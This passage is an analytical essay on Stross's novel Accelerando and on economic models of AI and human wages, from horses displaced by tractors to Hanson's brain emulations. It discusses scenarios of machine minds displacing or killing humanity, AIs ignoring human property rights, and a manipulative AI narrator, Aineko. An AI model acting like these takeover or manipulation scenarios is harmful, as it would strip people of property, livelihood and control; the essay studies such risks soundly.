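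The leaflet tells readers who remember dying that they are mistaken, because this is the first time they have been alive. They may take the dead person's name but have no claim to the property. The rule is sensible, since otherwise anyone with the software could manufacture an heir to any fortune. This may be what the leaflet means by "economic forgery", which it lists among the Offspring's possible motives, along with historical research, role-playing games and revenge. The humans know only that the Offspring run through a life and then transmit the person to receivers that charities operate on Saturn.

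At first, about a thousand immigrants of all kinds arrive each day. Shortly before the election, the resimulated begin arriving at one a second, which would double a population of six million in ten weeks. In a comment on the LessWrong post, Stross likens them to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a computer by sending it more requests than it can handle.

Gianni asks why the city doesn't store the newcomers as data until it has room. Amber answers that this would lead to denying them the vote, and that the whole society rests on the idea that "less competent intelligences" deserve consideration, by which she means everyone on Saturn. Implants and wormholes bewilder the newcomers, but the gap between them and Amber is tiny compared with the gap between Amber and the Offspring. If she could store people because they were slow to understand the world, the Offspring could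 do the same to her.

### The election

The accelerationistas, with Amber as their candidate, want to declare an emergency and devote everything to building a starship that would carry the population as uploads to an uninhabited brown dwarf, an object too small to burn like a star. The conservationists would rather stay as long as possible, then retreat gradually to the Kuiper belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune. Neither side proposes to fight the Offspring or bargain with them. Amber wonders whether somebody has manipulated the humans into arguing only about how to run away and how far.

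Manfred thinks both plans are bad. He expects a colony of uploads, which would take its technology along, to produce another runaway machine intelligence within a couple of billion seconds, or about sixty years. Settlers in the Kuiper belt would live in small sealed habitats, with nowhere to go if the other inhabitants reinvented Stalinism. He also tells Amber's team that the whole planet couldn't spare the energy for a ship both fast enough and big enough for everyone. Amber campaigns for the starship anyway, partly as cover for a different escape that the family is arranging in private.

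The campaign lasts about three minutes. Amber sends out about six million copies of herself, each adapted to its audience. About six of them decide they have become separate people and register as citizens, two defect to the other side, and one elopes with a swarm of honeybees. Rival campaigns call for a progressive income tax or for paving the entire planet. The conservatives win easily. Rita estimates that resimulated people and old-timers from Earth make up about 80 per cent of the population, and concludes that democracy is "a bad fit for lifeboats".

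Sirhan suspects that the Offspring sent the resimulated to swing the vote, so that humans would not divert resources from the Offspring. He may be right, but the voters had ordinary reasons to turn Amber down. They had free houses, and many had been alive for only a few weeks or months. If the Demolition really was centuries away, they had time to wait. Amber's team had also hidden its real plan from them, and Rita tells Sirhan that his family should stop thinking of people as "masses to be manipulated".

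Even if Amber had won, humans would have had no more influence over the Offspring. Everyone on Saturn can vote, including people who arrived last week, but only on how to use Saturn's own resources. The decision to demolish the planet belongs to the Offspring, who are not in its parliament and do not need its consent.

### The lobsters' offer

The family's private plan involves the uploaded lobsters that Manfred helped in the first chapter. They have prospered, and one now orbits Saturn as a blue, lobster-shaped starship three kilometres long. It reaches only a tenth of the speed of light, but it can carry stored copies of people out of the solar system without using up a planet's energy. The lobsters have also fetched a seed from which they hope to grow an alien router like the one Amber visited.

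In return, the lobsters want humans to explore and map the router network, because they can use a human view of it as a baseline. Humans therefore still have something to sell to the lobsters, though the Offspring show no interest in it. The explorers can leave backups behind. Sirhan, who has had enough adventure, decides to send one copy into storage and another exploring, while a third settles down with Rita to raise a family.

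In the last chapter, "Survivor", the refugees have settled around the brown dwarf that Amber's ship visited. They have strip-mined its planets, learned to build wormhole gates from router parts, and spread across about a hundred light years. In New Japan, a diamond cylinder fifty kilometres long, public machines make simple clothes for free, and refusing someone the necessities of life would be close to homicide. Their society is still poor by posthuman standards, since the Offspring have more matter and energy than fifty such systems. The refugees live around brown dwarfs and sunless planets, again in places that nobody richer seems to want.

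The LessWrong post doubts that such people would survive, because a single expansionist group of posthumans would endanger every brown dwarf. Amber theorizes that advanced minds stay close to home because leaving would cut them off from the fast exchange of information there. A commenter explains that by the time a probe reached another star, the economy that had paid for it would have changed a billion times over. The commenter rejects this as a reason for staying put, because investors could sell their claims to others. A seventy-year-old landowner can profit from planting oaks that take a century to mature, since a younger buyer will pay for the half-grown trees. Selling claims would be harder in Economics 2.0, where money goes stale so quickly, but a few patient investors would be enough.

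The novel also contains exceptions to Amber's theory. The cat tells Sirhan that the Offspring are sending a starship to bring something back from the router. Manfred points to a distant cluster of galaxies whose stars look as if somebody has mined them for metals. The refugees, who have far fewer resources than the Offspring, take over an entire system in a few centuries, and they are safe only if no posthuman nearby does the same.

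Stross considers the species extinct by then. In his comment on the LessWrong post, he adds that the people in the last chapter are simulations that Aineko runs for its own reasons. The chapter gives some evidence against this. Aineko complains that it can't steal a copy of Manfred from the temple that stores him and has to ask for one, which would be odd if it were already running the whole world. But if Manfred is right that the cat was putting on a show, the complaint could be part of it.

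### Whether there was a war

Stross describes no invasion or battle for Earth from "Nightfall" to the end, but several speakers inside and outside the story suggest that what happens is worse than displacement without war.

In "Nightfall" the narrator expects that "there will probably be a war" between the people who still have bodies and the minds in the cloud, but he never reports one. An earlier bulletin describes clouds of tiny machines removing the last traces of human cities from most of Europe and the coasts of North America, but leaves out what happened to the inhabitants. His later remark that the newest Offspring are less openly hostile implies that their predecessors were hostile. Stross says that the narrator is Aineko. The start of "Survivor" contains a small hint of this, when the narrator wonders in the first person whom he will meet. If Stross means it, the bulletins come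 from a posthuman that manipulates people, so they may be unreliable.

Pamela, who lived through these decades, speaks of ethnic cleansing, starvation and forced conversion. She may have seen some of it, but she refuses uploading, backups and implants on principle, so she might count a neighbour who uploaded willingly as a victim of forced conversion. The starvation is easier to believe, given what the narrator says about Earth's plants.

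Amber warns the voters that the Offspring will turn them into computronium, but she is asking for their votes. In private, her campaign manager, Annette, tells the team that they don't know whether there is a direct threat, and that the Offspring might be enlightened enough to leave humans alone. Annette's doubts deserve more weight than Amber's speeches because they weaken the campaign's own case.

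The only fighting Stross shows at Saturn is over Amber's debts. When the bailiffs threaten to destroy the city, Pamela flies out to meet them in an antique space capsule, carrying a fake cat with the Slug inside, the alien pyramid scheme that came home with Amber's ship. A mushroom cloud rises over Saturn and Pamela dies, but the Slug escapes into Economics 2.0. This is the humans' only real counterattack. By the 2080s, an arms race against the Slug has made Economics 2.0 obsolete, but the Offspring keep dismantling planets.

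Stross makes the strongest claim in "Crib sheet: Accelerando", a 2013 commentary on his blog, where he wrote that "most of humanity is wiped out" and that the Offspring then bring people back in mutilated form. In his comment on the LessWrong post, he puts most of the deaths before "Elector". That doesn't fit the chapter very well, because it gives the human population as six billion, or sixty billion if copies and simulations count as people. Stross may regard uploading as a kind of death, in which case most of humanity had died by the 2040s, when eight people in ten had uploaded.

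The better evidence for mass death is that nobody describes an evacuation of Earth. In "Elector", billions of people live on Earth and six million on Saturn, and by "Survivor" Earth no longer exists. At a thousand arrivals a day, moving six billion people to Saturn would take more than sixteen thousand years. Some may have uploaded, and the Offspring may have stored others, but it is hard to see how everyone could have escaped.

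In the 2013 commentary, Stross compares humans to the dodo, "a fat, slow-moving, tasty resource". Sailors ate dodos, and the pigs and rats that came with them ate the eggs, but this was not a war, because a war needs two sides that can hurt each other. The Offspring may have displaced humans without a war in the same sense, which does not mean the displacement was peaceful.

### Why owning the planet did not help

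Humans owned Earth long before the Offspring existed, but much of what the Offspring took first had no owner, so they didn't have to buy it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming other planets, and the novel describes the scramble for the asteroids as a land grab, with Greenpeace squatters holding out on two of them. Nobody owned the sunlight either. Machines closer to the sun could take the light before it reached a farmer's field without paying her, and her crops would fail even though she still owned the land.

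Even valid title to property may be worthless by the time of "Elector". The leaflet lists buying title to a planet among things that are legal but stupid, next to buying a bridge. The economist Robin Hanson expects machine minds to respect human property because they would rely on the same laws to deal with one another. In the novel, members of Economics 2.0 now deal with one another under their own system, so they can ignore a human's property deeds without making their own contracts less secure. They still use the old laws when it suits them, as Amber's creditors do.

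The minds around the sun do bargain with humans at one point. They open negotiations for access to the router while Amber's ship is on its way there, and the Ring Imperium prospers for a time. They need Amber's cooperation because the router is nearly three light years away and she has the only ship near it, whereas they can take Earth apart without anyone's help.

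## Draught horses, wages and the limits of comparative advantage

The Vile Offspring have no use for human labour, but they want the ground humans live on. American farm horses similarly lost their work and most of the land that fed them in the first half of the twentieth century. Economists have compared human workers to these horses for decades.

### How tractors replaced horses

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). By 1960 fewer than 3 million remained. Tractors provided 11 per cent of the pulling power on farms in 1920, about 65 per cent in 1940 and 97 per cent in 1960. The number of working horses in towns fell even faster, from about 3.5 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

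A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. Feeding the country's working animals took 93 million acres in 1915 but only 5 million by 1960, and farmers used most of the freed land to grow food and fibre for people. A horse therefore had to earn its owner more than he could make by selling crops from those three acres, whereas a tractor's fuel came from off the farm. Horses also took time to look after. By 1944, nearly half the farm labour saved by tractors was time no longer spent caring for animals.

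Horses did have a comparative advantage, and farmers made use of it. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, found that farmers used them mainly to pull light equipment such as planters and cultivators. Horses were most common in the South, on cotton and tobacco farms too small to pay for a tractor. In 1956, horse-drawn planters still covered about 12 per cent of the land sown with corn and cotton planters. But two-thirds of the farms that worked their animals that year did so on fewer than ten days, and they had to feed them all year. About 49 per cent of the horses and mules that left farms in 1956 became animal food, mostly for dogs and cats, compared with 6 per cent in 1940.

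The changeover took decades, partly because horses got cheaper. Olmstead and Rhode argue that the prices of horses and feed responded to the spread of tractors, which helps explain why earlier studies had found little difference in cost between horses and tractors. A horse that a farmer already owns may be worth feeding for a few more seasons, even if nobody would raise a new one. In 1940, four-fifths of the farms that had a tractor still kept horses or mules.

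### Leontief's comparison

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, thought computers would do to workers what tractors had done to horses. He made the comparison in a 1983 chapter for the US National Academy of Engineering, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted. Farmers could have delayed the tractor by feeding their horses less, he wrote, just as workers can delay automation by accepting lower pay. But tractors kept improving, and there is a limit to how little a horse can eat. He thought the theory that a displaced worker will always find another job was no sounder than the same theory about horses.

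He had warned earlier that productivity figures would hide the problem. If the harvest stays the same while the number of horses falls, output per horse rises every year, so the horses seem to be doing better than ever even as farmers get rid of them.

Leontief did not expect people to end up like the horses, though. Leontief (1979) wrote in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote. If horses had been able to vote, he joked in the later chapter, Congress could have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the military budget. He wanted people to work shorter hours, with government payments to make up the lost income. He opposed making it up through higher hourly wages, because that would give employers another reason to buy machines.

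Unlike horses, people also own property. A horse's owner kept the income from its work and decided whether to breed another. A person whose work no longer covers her living costs can draw on savings or get help from relatives or the state.

It is unclear how much being customers helps people, because companies can sell to the machines' owners instead. But people can still hire one another with whatever money they have, which horses never could. A village might even cut itself off from the machines and go on trading as before, if it kept its land.

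### A gardener and an AI system

The earlier example of loaves and chairs showed that a person always has something to sell to a robot's owner. Whether she can live on what she earns depends on what else the robots need.

Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports in a day or, using robots, tend 20 gardens. A gardener can write 1 report or tend 4 gardens. Reports sell for $10 each, and tending a garden brings in $20. The system's owner can make $1,000 a day from reports or $400 from gardens. Now suppose he has promised a client to tend four gardens. He can take the system off reports for a fifth of the day, which costs him $200, or pay the gardener $80. Hiring her saves him $120, and she makes $80 instead of the $10 she could have earned by writing a report.

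Her food grows on an acre that rents for $5 a day. Everything else she needs, including the farm work, costs $25, so she has $50 a day left over.

Now suppose that each AI system runs on solar power and also needs an acre, for the panels. If chips are scarce, an extra acre of panels is no use to anyone. Companies bid against one another for the chips, which rent for nearly $1,000 a day, while land still rents for $5, so the gardener can still afford an acre.

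But if anyone can get the chips for another system for $100 a day, land is the only limit on how many systems companies can run. Each new system makes $1,000 a day, so a company can pay up to $900 a day for an acre, and competition will push the rent close to that. The gardener now needs $925 a day to live. She still gains from trading with the system's owner, but she can't charge him more than $200, because above that he would use the system instead. At best her work is worth a fifth of what the system produces, and she needs as much land as it does.

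Cheaper reports wouldn't help the gardener. At $3 a report, a system would earn $300 a day and could pay $200 for an acre, but the most she could charge would fall to $60, because the reports she saves the owner would also be worth less.

The result changes if the gardener owns the acre. She can then lease it out for $900, earn $80 from gardening and spend $925 on living, which leaves her $55, the same as she would have had as an owner before the bidding started. With two acres she would be rich. The result also changes if the law keeps solar panels off farmland, because her rent then stays at $5. She is ruined only if the AI systems need something she needs too, she doesn't own any of it, and nobody stops the bidding.

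### Noah Smith's case for high wages

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) argues from the case where chips are scarce. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value an hour doing a doctor's work or $2,000 doing an electrical engineer's, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the computer on a patient means giving up $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the human. If AI makes society rich enough, people may happily pay $2,000 for the appointment.

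Many readers thought Smith was promising that this would happen. When he reposted the essay on Noahpinion in 2026, he pointed out that he had only called it possible, and that it depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Computing power is such a limit, but energy is not. If the owners of AI bid up the price of energy far enough, he wrote, people might be unable to afford food. He mentions that cash crops are thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s, because the market sent local resources to richer people far away. He expects governments to prevent anything like this, and he now presents the essay as an argument for some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres use.

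Smith also claims that computing power can never become plentiful enough to undermine his argument, because a richer society will always find more valuable things to do with it. This is the weakest part of the essay. Once there is enough computing power to do all the engineering worth $2,000 an hour, people will use the rest for work worth $1,500, and eventually someone will use it to see patients. From then on, the human doctor can charge only a fifth of what the computer costs, since she does a fifth as much, so she gets $10 an hour if the computer costs $50.

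His claim that chips will stay scarce for a long time is better supported. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, while energy prices have changed much less, so something other than energy must be limiting production.

### When machines can do every task

Smith recommends a formal economic model from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task a human can. The model breaks all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Each year, machines can do harder tasks. Each task is more productive when the others get done too, just as a restaurant with fifty cooks and one waiter can serve only as many meals as the waiter can carry. As long as some tasks still need people, people are in the waiter's position, and their wages can be high.

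Workers lose that position when machines can do the last task. This can happen earlier if automation gets so far ahead of investment that displaced workers crowd into the few tasks left. After that, a worker earns only what a machine doing the same job would earn. In a simulation where machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before the end. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. Output then grows by 18 per cent a year.

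The model's wage collapse is less severe than the word suggests. With the model's starting values, the wage falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 units to 0.5, and stays there. Someone earning $60,000 would end up on about $21,000, which would be hard to live on in a rich country but is well above subsistence. The collapse can also be temporary. In one scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly but a long tail of harder ones remains, and wages start rising again after about nine years, once investment has caught up.

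Korinek and Suh then add a resource nobody can make more of, such as land, minerals or sunlight, and give it a tenth of the economy's income. In their mildest scenario, machines never master every task, and wages would otherwise rise for ever. With the fixed resource, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after about 25, because each additional machine has less land and fewer minerals to work with and so earns less than the one before. People stop adding machines once a machine earns only enough to cover its wear and tear and make the wait worthwhile, which in the model means 14 per cent a year. Workers' pay falls to the same level, 0.14 units instead of 0.5.

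But if AI also speeds up research, everything becomes more productive and wages can rise very fast. Korinek and Suh expect both effects but don't combine them in one model, so they can't tell which would be larger.

They also look at what voters might do about it. A society could reserve some jobs for humans, such as priest and judge, or slow automation to the pace at which wages grow fastest. That would keep wages rising, but in the simulation output eventually ends up a tiny fraction of what it could have been. A country that chose this would become very poor compared with any neighbour that did not, much like the refugees on Saturn.

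### The no-AGI zone

Workers do better in the model in Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), where computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that AI can do any job given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. AI eventually takes over or shares all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and doing science. People may keep some other work to themselves, perhaps in the arts or hospitality.

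In this model, nobody earns more than it would cost to replace them with a computer. This caps pay while the rest of the economy keeps growing, so workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that all computers together might one day perform 10^54. If so, the brains of eight billion people would provide less than one part in 10^26 of the total computing power.

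A tiny share of a huge economy can still be a good income, and Restrepo proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Suppose a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things as people did before. They would make as much as they used to earn. If they had been earning less than that outside, the move would increase total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they can't have been earning less. The result applies to total wages, so some workers, such as accountants, could still lose most of their pay if they turned out to be especially cheap to replace.

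Restrepo notes that the proof fails if the zone also needs some other scarce resource that the AGI economy wants. The gardener has this problem, because a fence doesn't help her if she can't afford to rent the field inside it. Restrepo adds in a footnote that even then, wages and income from land together would not fall, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of humanity as a whole and of a gardener who owns her acre, but many people, like a gardener who rents, own their labour and no land.

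### Wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett puts land at the centre of his argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He starts from a standard formula for what an economy produces:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. If AGI can do anything a worker can, each AGI counts as another worker in L. The wage is what one more worker adds to output.

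Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, and that AGI multiplies both labour and capital by 1,000 while land stays fixed. Output then grows about 500-fold, but there are 1,000 times as many workers, so the wage falls by about half. That is bad but survivable, and technology would only have to double to make up for it.

The worker loses most in access to land. Rent rises about 500-fold while the wage halves, so a day's pay rents only a thousandth as much land as before. In the formula, better technology doesn't let a day's pay rent more land, because it raises wages and rents by the same proportion. The worker would need technology that grows the same food on far less land.

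Before the Industrial Revolution, there was a limit to how far wages could fall. If workers couldn't afford to eat, some died, labour became scarcer and pay recovered. Barnett points out that AGIs remove this limit, because they would go on working for whatever it costs to run them, which could be less than it costs to feed a person. He accepts that people would keep a comparative advantage in something, but he doesn't accept that it would earn them enough to eat.

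Barnett expects new technology to hold wages up for a while, possibly many years after AGI arrives, but not for ever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply output by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to think that growth must stop eventually, but it is weak evidence about the next hundred years. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He presents these figures as guesses, and the formula can't produce them.

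Barnett thinks people could live on investments, welfare or charity, so he doesn't predict that they will starve. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) goes further and says that full automation will probably make most people much better off even as wages collapse. Barnett and his colleagues published it on the website of their own company, which works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in believing this. In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson similarly counts on investment income to support people, but people whose work nobody needs can't go on strike to protect that income.

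### Replies and models from 2026

The argument over comparative advantage continued in 2026. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a reply to a more optimistic writer named Oks, objects that the principle doesn't predict how many jobs there will be or who will get the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that people may pay for human athletes and companions just as they still keep horses for pleasure, but notes that far fewer horses exist than before. The United States had about 5.3 million horses in 1999, almost all for recreation. That was more than in 1960, but only a fifth of the number on farms in 1918.

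Optimists can reply that trade with more productive partners usually raises wages. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the example of Italians, who earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. It concludes that the simplest models predict rising wages after full automation, unless robots are better than people at everything by the same proportion. But it accepts that wages could fall to zero if something else workers need is scarce. Italians benefit from trade partly because foreigners can't easily outbid them for all of Italy's farmland.

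In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the cost of any work that can be measured to fall towards zero, which would make human checking of that work the scarce and valuable input. This seems plausible while people can still tell good work from bad. It would not help the Macxes, who can't check the work of Aineko, their robotic cat.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (October 2026) presents a model in which labour income need not disappear even as the share of tasks that require a human approaches zero. Technology that makes the remaining workers more productive can make up for the lost tasks, and so can enough investment in capital. Adding artificial workers may raise or lower human pay, depending on how easily they replace humans. If capital receives a third of all income, for example, adding them raises human pay only when replacing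 people is fairly difficult. When humans and artificial workers are interchangeable, as Barnett assumes, adding artificial workers lowers human pay.

### What has happened to workers and prices so far

None of these models describes the present economy, in which most people still have jobs that AI can't fully do. The evidence on young workers is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In France, *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear drop in total employment.

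This could be the start of something larger or an ordinary shift between occupations. Early on, we might not be able to tell which from total employment. In 1920, tractors already provided 11 per cent of the pulling power on American farms, but the number of horses and mules was only about 3 per cent below its peak.

Clearer evidence of AI companies outbidding ordinary buyers comes from the market for memory chips, which data centres and phones both need. The market research firm IDC says that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available capacity. Android Authority (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* that IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by about 29 per cent in 2026, and shipments of phones costing less than $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

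People who buy cheap phones are in the same position as the gardener who rents, except that they can keep an old phone for another year, and the memory shortage will probably ease as companies open new factories. Korinek and Suh likewise distinguish chips, which may be scarce for a time, from land and minerals, which nobody can make more of.

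## The Age of Em: humans as retired owners

A person who loses her wages to machines can still live well on what she owns. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks most of humanity could end up in this position once engineers can copy human brains into computers. Hanson (1994) described the idea in *If Uploads Come First*, an article for the magazine *Extropy*, and Hanson (2016) expanded it into a book, *The Age of Em*. "Em," short for brain emulation, is his word for an upload, or copied brain.

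Hanson assumes that copying a brain will be easier than understanding one. A programmer can move an old program to a new computer without knowing why it works, as long as she knows the language it is written in. In the same way, scientists who can model individual brain cells and their connections could build a working copy of a whole brain without knowing how it thinks. The copy would have the original's memories and skills, so it could start work straight away.

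### Why em wages fall

Hanson's ems push down their own wages by making copies, as the novel's uploads do. Suppose, in his example, that a contract lawyer's hardware costs $2 an hour to rent and she would find life worth living on $5. An investor offers to lend a new copy the money to set itself up. The copy can repay the loan from its fees, so she agrees, and she keeps agreeing to more copies until fees fall to $5. Then an em who is content with $3 does the same. Fees would still fall if most lawyers refused to copy themselves, because a few willing ems can supply the whole market. Hanson expected a large fraction of all contract lawyers to be copies of one person.

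In the book, he estimates that once 1,000 people have become ems and engineers have found 1,000 useful ways to tweak them, nearly all wages will have fallen to no more than about four times the cost of the hardware. The lawyer would then earn no more than about $8 an hour. Most working ems would be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to em jobs, who would be about as exceptional as Olympic medallists or heads of state. These ems might work 12 hours of their own day, mostly in virtual offices. Many would be "spurs", copies that an em makes for a single task and then ends or retires.

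An em on a subsistence wage doesn't go hungry, because a virtual banquet costs almost nothing, while a human lawyer needs real food and a real house. An em running at a thousand times human speed also gets through a year of the lawyer's contract work in about two hours. Hanson thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers, since the first ems would have clumsy bodies or none.

Much of an em's wage pays for hardware, energy and cooling, so that money goes to whoever owns the computers, the power stations and the land under them. At the start, all of those owners are human.

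### An economy that doubles every month

The typical em in the book runs about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. If it asks a person a question and she takes a minute to reply, the wait feels like nearly 17 hours to the em. A robot body that felt natural to such an em would be two millimetres tall. Ems would crowd into a few hot, dense cities. They would leave the other planets alone because the journey would feel far too long at their speed.

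Hanson expects the em economy to double every month or so, based partly on history. In the book's *Introduction*, he estimates that the number of foragers doubled about every 250,000 years and the number of farmers about every 1,000, while the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Farming sped up growth about 250-fold, and industry about 67-fold. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. He gets a similar figure from factories, since a machine shop today can produce machinery equal to its own in one to three months. Today a company that doubled its machines every few months would soon run out of workers, but factories could build ems as fast as anything else.

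Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two before something stranger replaces it, although a typical em would experience this as several thousand years. He calls his estimates from history "clearly fantastic predictions", based on only a few data points.

Bryan Caplan, an economist in the same department, thinks they are much worse than that. In an exchange with Hanson on Econlib (2016), he argued that even zoning could stop such growth, and that an economy doubling every month would hit new obstacles faster and faster. He put the chance of monthly doubling at one in a million, even if ems arrive. Hanson answered that a sceptic could have said the same before farming or industry. That is a fair objection to such low odds, but it only shows that growth can speed up a great deal. A machine shop that can copy itself in three months still needs a site and a power line for the copy,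 and those can take years to get.

### Living on investments

If the economy doubles every month, an investment that keeps pace doubles twelve times in a year and grows 4,096-fold. Savings of $10,000 become almost $41 million. With the economy doubling every 15 years, as it does now, the same growth would take 180 years.

People with small savings also have to pay their bills while those savings grow. Suppose savings double every month and two neighbours each owe $3,000 at the end of each month. One starts with $3,100 and has $3,200 left after the first month's bills and about $413,000 after a year. The other starts with $2,900, has $2,800 left after the first month, and can't pay her bills in the fifth. So a little more than one month's living costs is enough to make someone rich. If the economy took a year to double, either neighbour would need about $50,000 to live off her returns for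 good, and at today's pace about $780,000.

These sums assume that bills stay the same. That is reasonable for clothes, which em factories could make very cheaply, but not for land. If rents double every month along with the economy, a tenant's savings only keep up with them, so someone who starts with enough for 33 months' rent can pay for 33 months, even if her savings grow into the millions. That would outlast Hanson's em era, but the neighbour with $3,100 would lose her home in the second month if she spent all her money on rent. Rents might rise more slowly where humans live, though, because Hanson expects them to live far from the em cities.

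Many investments would not keep pace either. Shares in a firm that sells lunches to office workers would probably become worthless, and a house in a town without ems might gain very little. Hanson therefore advises people to spread their money widely and rely less on wages. In 1994 he suggested letting people exchange part of their future wages for shares in investment funds. They would have to do this early, because nobody will pay much for wages that are about to disappear. Later, they might be too slow to manage their own money, since a typical em would have 19 years to act first if a person took a week to decide whether to sell.

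### A smaller share of a larger total

Hanson expects humans as a group to get much richer while their share of all wealth falls. Suppose humans start with 90 per cent of all wealth and ems with 10 per cent, and any fortune doubles each month if its owner reinvests all the returns. Ems reinvest everything, but humans spend a quarter of their returns. After a year, humans are 825 times as rich as they were and own 64 per cent of the total. After two years, they are about 680,000 times as rich as at the start and own 27 per cent.

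Spending that much would take some effort. By the end of the first year, someone who began with $10,000 would have to spend more than a million dollars a month. Someone who starts with $100,000 and spends $3,000 a month ends the year with $397 million, only 3 per cent less than if she had spent nothing. So ordinary living costs would barely reduce the human share.

A better reason to expect it to fall is that selection would strongly favor ems who invest well. Ems who are reluctant to copy themselves end up with less of the wealth, and so do ems who copy themselves just for company. After many generations of copying, most wealth belongs to ems who put their money and time into whatever brings the highest long-run return. Humans would invest alongside them with tastes that evolved for other purposes. Hanson told readers who didn't want to be copied in large numbers to get used to leaving "a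 rich but marginalized lineage".

Caplan objects to the word "marginalized". He asks whether anyone should feel sorry for the majority shareholders of General Motors because they don't assemble the cars themselves. But shareholders are in charge only while they hold a majority and the courts enforce their rights. In the example where a quarter is spent, humans lose their majority in the seventeenth month.

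People who own nothing get none of this growth. Hanson thought governments should tax ems and give the money to whoever would otherwise lose out, rather than ban copying. He admits in a footnote that, if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. Other humans could also easily afford to help, since one per cent of that $397 million would support a neighbour for 110 years at $3,000 a month. But the neighbour needs help in the first few months, before anyone has made a fortune and while governments that rely on taxing wages are losing revenue.

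The philosopher Nick Bostrom is gloomier about the owners. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*, quotes his description of a Malthusian state, in which the population has grown until incomes can barely support it. Most humans in that state are "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings". Humans can't have children fast enough to reach it within the two years of Hanson's era, but Bostrom's forecast could still come true afterward.

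### Why ems might leave human property alone

Hanson points out in his summary of the chapter on humans that they originally own everything from which the em economy grows. He then asks why workers today don't kill pensioners and take their savings. He answers that workers have retired parents and friends, and that they depend on the same laws and banks as pensioners, so robbing one group would make everyone's savings less secure.

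He made the same point in 1994 with the example of short people killing all the tall people. They don't, because blond people might be next and because some of their best friends are tall. He thought violence was more likely between groups that live apart, so he wanted ems to live, work, borrow and trade through the same institutions as everyone else. Treating them as property or banishing them to space would give them a grievance and a separate society.

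Ems have an extra reason to protect slow people's savings, because they expect to become slow themselves. Hanson thinks that after a few centuries of experience, an em's mind gets too inflexible to compete with younger ones, and that it can then retire cheaply by running at a lower speed. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gives an example in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). If a year at full speed costs $100, a year at a thousandth of that speed costs 10 cents, and an em with $10 invested at 1 per cent can pay for it indefinitely. The retired em would experience about a week every twenty years and would be as helpless against fast ems as any human, so a working em that voted to rob slow humans would set a precedent for robbing it in retirement.

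### How long the protection would last

Having a biological body divides a society much more clearly than height does. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar objection about AIs. Farmers don't think of another farmer as a thief for taking a hen's eggs, and AIs could likewise respect one another's property while ignoring ours. AIs might also be able to check that a partner is honest by inspecting its mind, which humans couldn't do. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and control of all the big decisions, and they expect the human residents to end up with both despite those laws.

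Hanson's humans differ from mice and hens because they would have helped finance the em economy, and because ems would start out remembering that they had been human. England's monasteries are a better comparison. Between 1536 and 1541 Henry VIII closed them and took their land, much of which he then sold. Many of the monks received pensions. English property law survived, and the new owners had good reason to support it. Monks were easy to distinguish from other landowners, and the king was strong enough to act against them without threatening everyone else.

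Caplan objected that a small risk per generation of ems adds up quickly in human time. If each generation has only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, and about a hundred generations fit into one human year, the chance over that year is around 40 per cent. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. Caplan wasn't satisfied and asked him what was wrong with the calculation.

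The arithmetic is correct, but Caplan made up the 0.5 per cent. At 0.05 per cent a generation, the risk over the year would be only about 5 per cent. But history gives little reason to choose the lower figure, because no human legal system has protected the same families' property for a hundred generations. Social ties between ems and humans would weaken too. An em that remembers its human sister would have lived a thousand years by her next birthday, and a phone call with her would take weeks of its time.

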